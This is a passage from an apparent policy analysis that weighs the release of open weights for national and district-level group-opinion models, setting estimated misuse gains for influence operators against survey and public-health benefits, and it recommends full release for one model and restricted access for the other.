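| Detection with open weights | Investigators catch half the fake accounts, with or without the model | Nobody sees the queries |
| Detection on a hosted service | Slightly better | The host notices one in five sustained misuses |

Suppose the true split in every group is ten points away from even on some question, and the tools' errors follow a bell curve with the typical error as its standard deviation. The national model would then identify the majority side correctly for 89.4% of groups and the chatbot for 88.0%, or 19.7 and 19.4 groups out of 22. The district model would be right for 87% of groups and the chatbot for 70%, or 52 and 42 groups out of 60.

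#### The national model

On average, an operator using the model learns the correct majority view for a third of a group more than with a chatbot, and published polls would often have already shown that view. For message tuning, suppose the chatbot picks the better of two messages for a group 65% of the time and the national model does so 66% of the time. If the better message changes 3% of minds and the worse one 1%, as in the heat-pump example, the extra percentage point moves 20 more people in every 100,000. The typical operator gains 10 people, and one with an audience of 5 million gains 1,000, some of whom will soon change back. In a test with 400 judgements, judges choose the fake constituency built with the model as the more credible one 51% of the time, which is well within the range expected by chance.

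On the benefit side, suppose 200 survey teams each save $3,000 a year on pilot interviews. A hosted service could save most of them the same amount, but it would cost money to run and would exclude teams that aren't allowed to send confidential data elsewhere.

I would release everything, including the weights. The developer should publish the error and sample size for each group, name the groups for which the model is unreliable, and check whether the model's improvement over the chatbot is much larger for any one group than the average. If the chatbot were off by 16 points for one religious minority and the model by 9, the developer should remove that group from the training data before release, unless good published surveys of it already exist.

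Higher accuracy on survey questions is unlikely to change this decision. With an error of 6 points, the model would be right about 21 groups, only 1.6 more than the chatbot. The decision depends much more on the assumption that the model is hardly better than a chatbot at choosing messages. Suppose the developer had also trained it on records of people changing their minds, and it picked the better message 85% of the time. It would move 400 more people in every 100,000, or 20,000 in the audience of 5 million, which could decide a close vote. I would then withhold the weights and the persuasion data and allow only queries about questionnaires, even if the model's survey scores had not changed.

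#### The district model

In this case, an operator would correctly identify the majority opinion in ten more groups with the model than with a chatbot. There is a 30% chance that the neighbour could get such data anyway, so the expected gain is seven groups, or about 21,000 people. These people, some of whom gave the interviews, bear the risk. Defenders can do little in response because they cannot see the operator's forecasts and residents cannot take back their opinions.

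Group-response models also have benefits that don't require making the model downloadable. Health officials could learn which communities distrust a clinic, and mediators could test a proposal for autonomy before presenting it.

I would not release the weights, the interviews or district-level query access. Hosting the model would not protect the most narrowly defined groups well enough, because four in five sustained misuses would go unnoticed. The developer can publish the code, a paper without district figures, and region-wide results on health and schools. Staff could run approved questions for health officials and mediators, using a version trained without the answers on sovereignty or resistance. They should keep the server outside the control of both governments and let people from the communities help choose the questions, if they can do so safely.

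If the model turned out to be much less accurate than assumed, the decision would stand for a different reason. With an error of 19 points, it would give an operator no new information, but it would misclassify 18 of the 60 groups, and a government might punish a community for a loyalty or disloyalty that the model wrongly predicted.

The decision assumes that nobody else has comparable data, and it could be reversed if that is wrong. If a research institute had already published a survey of similar size and date, with the same questions and a breakdown for each group in each district, the neighbour could read the answers there, and withholding the model would mainly hurt the mediators. I would then open district-level queries to reviewed users, and consider releasing the weights if tests showed that the model added nothing on questions the institute had not asked. The individual interviews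 should stay private in either case.
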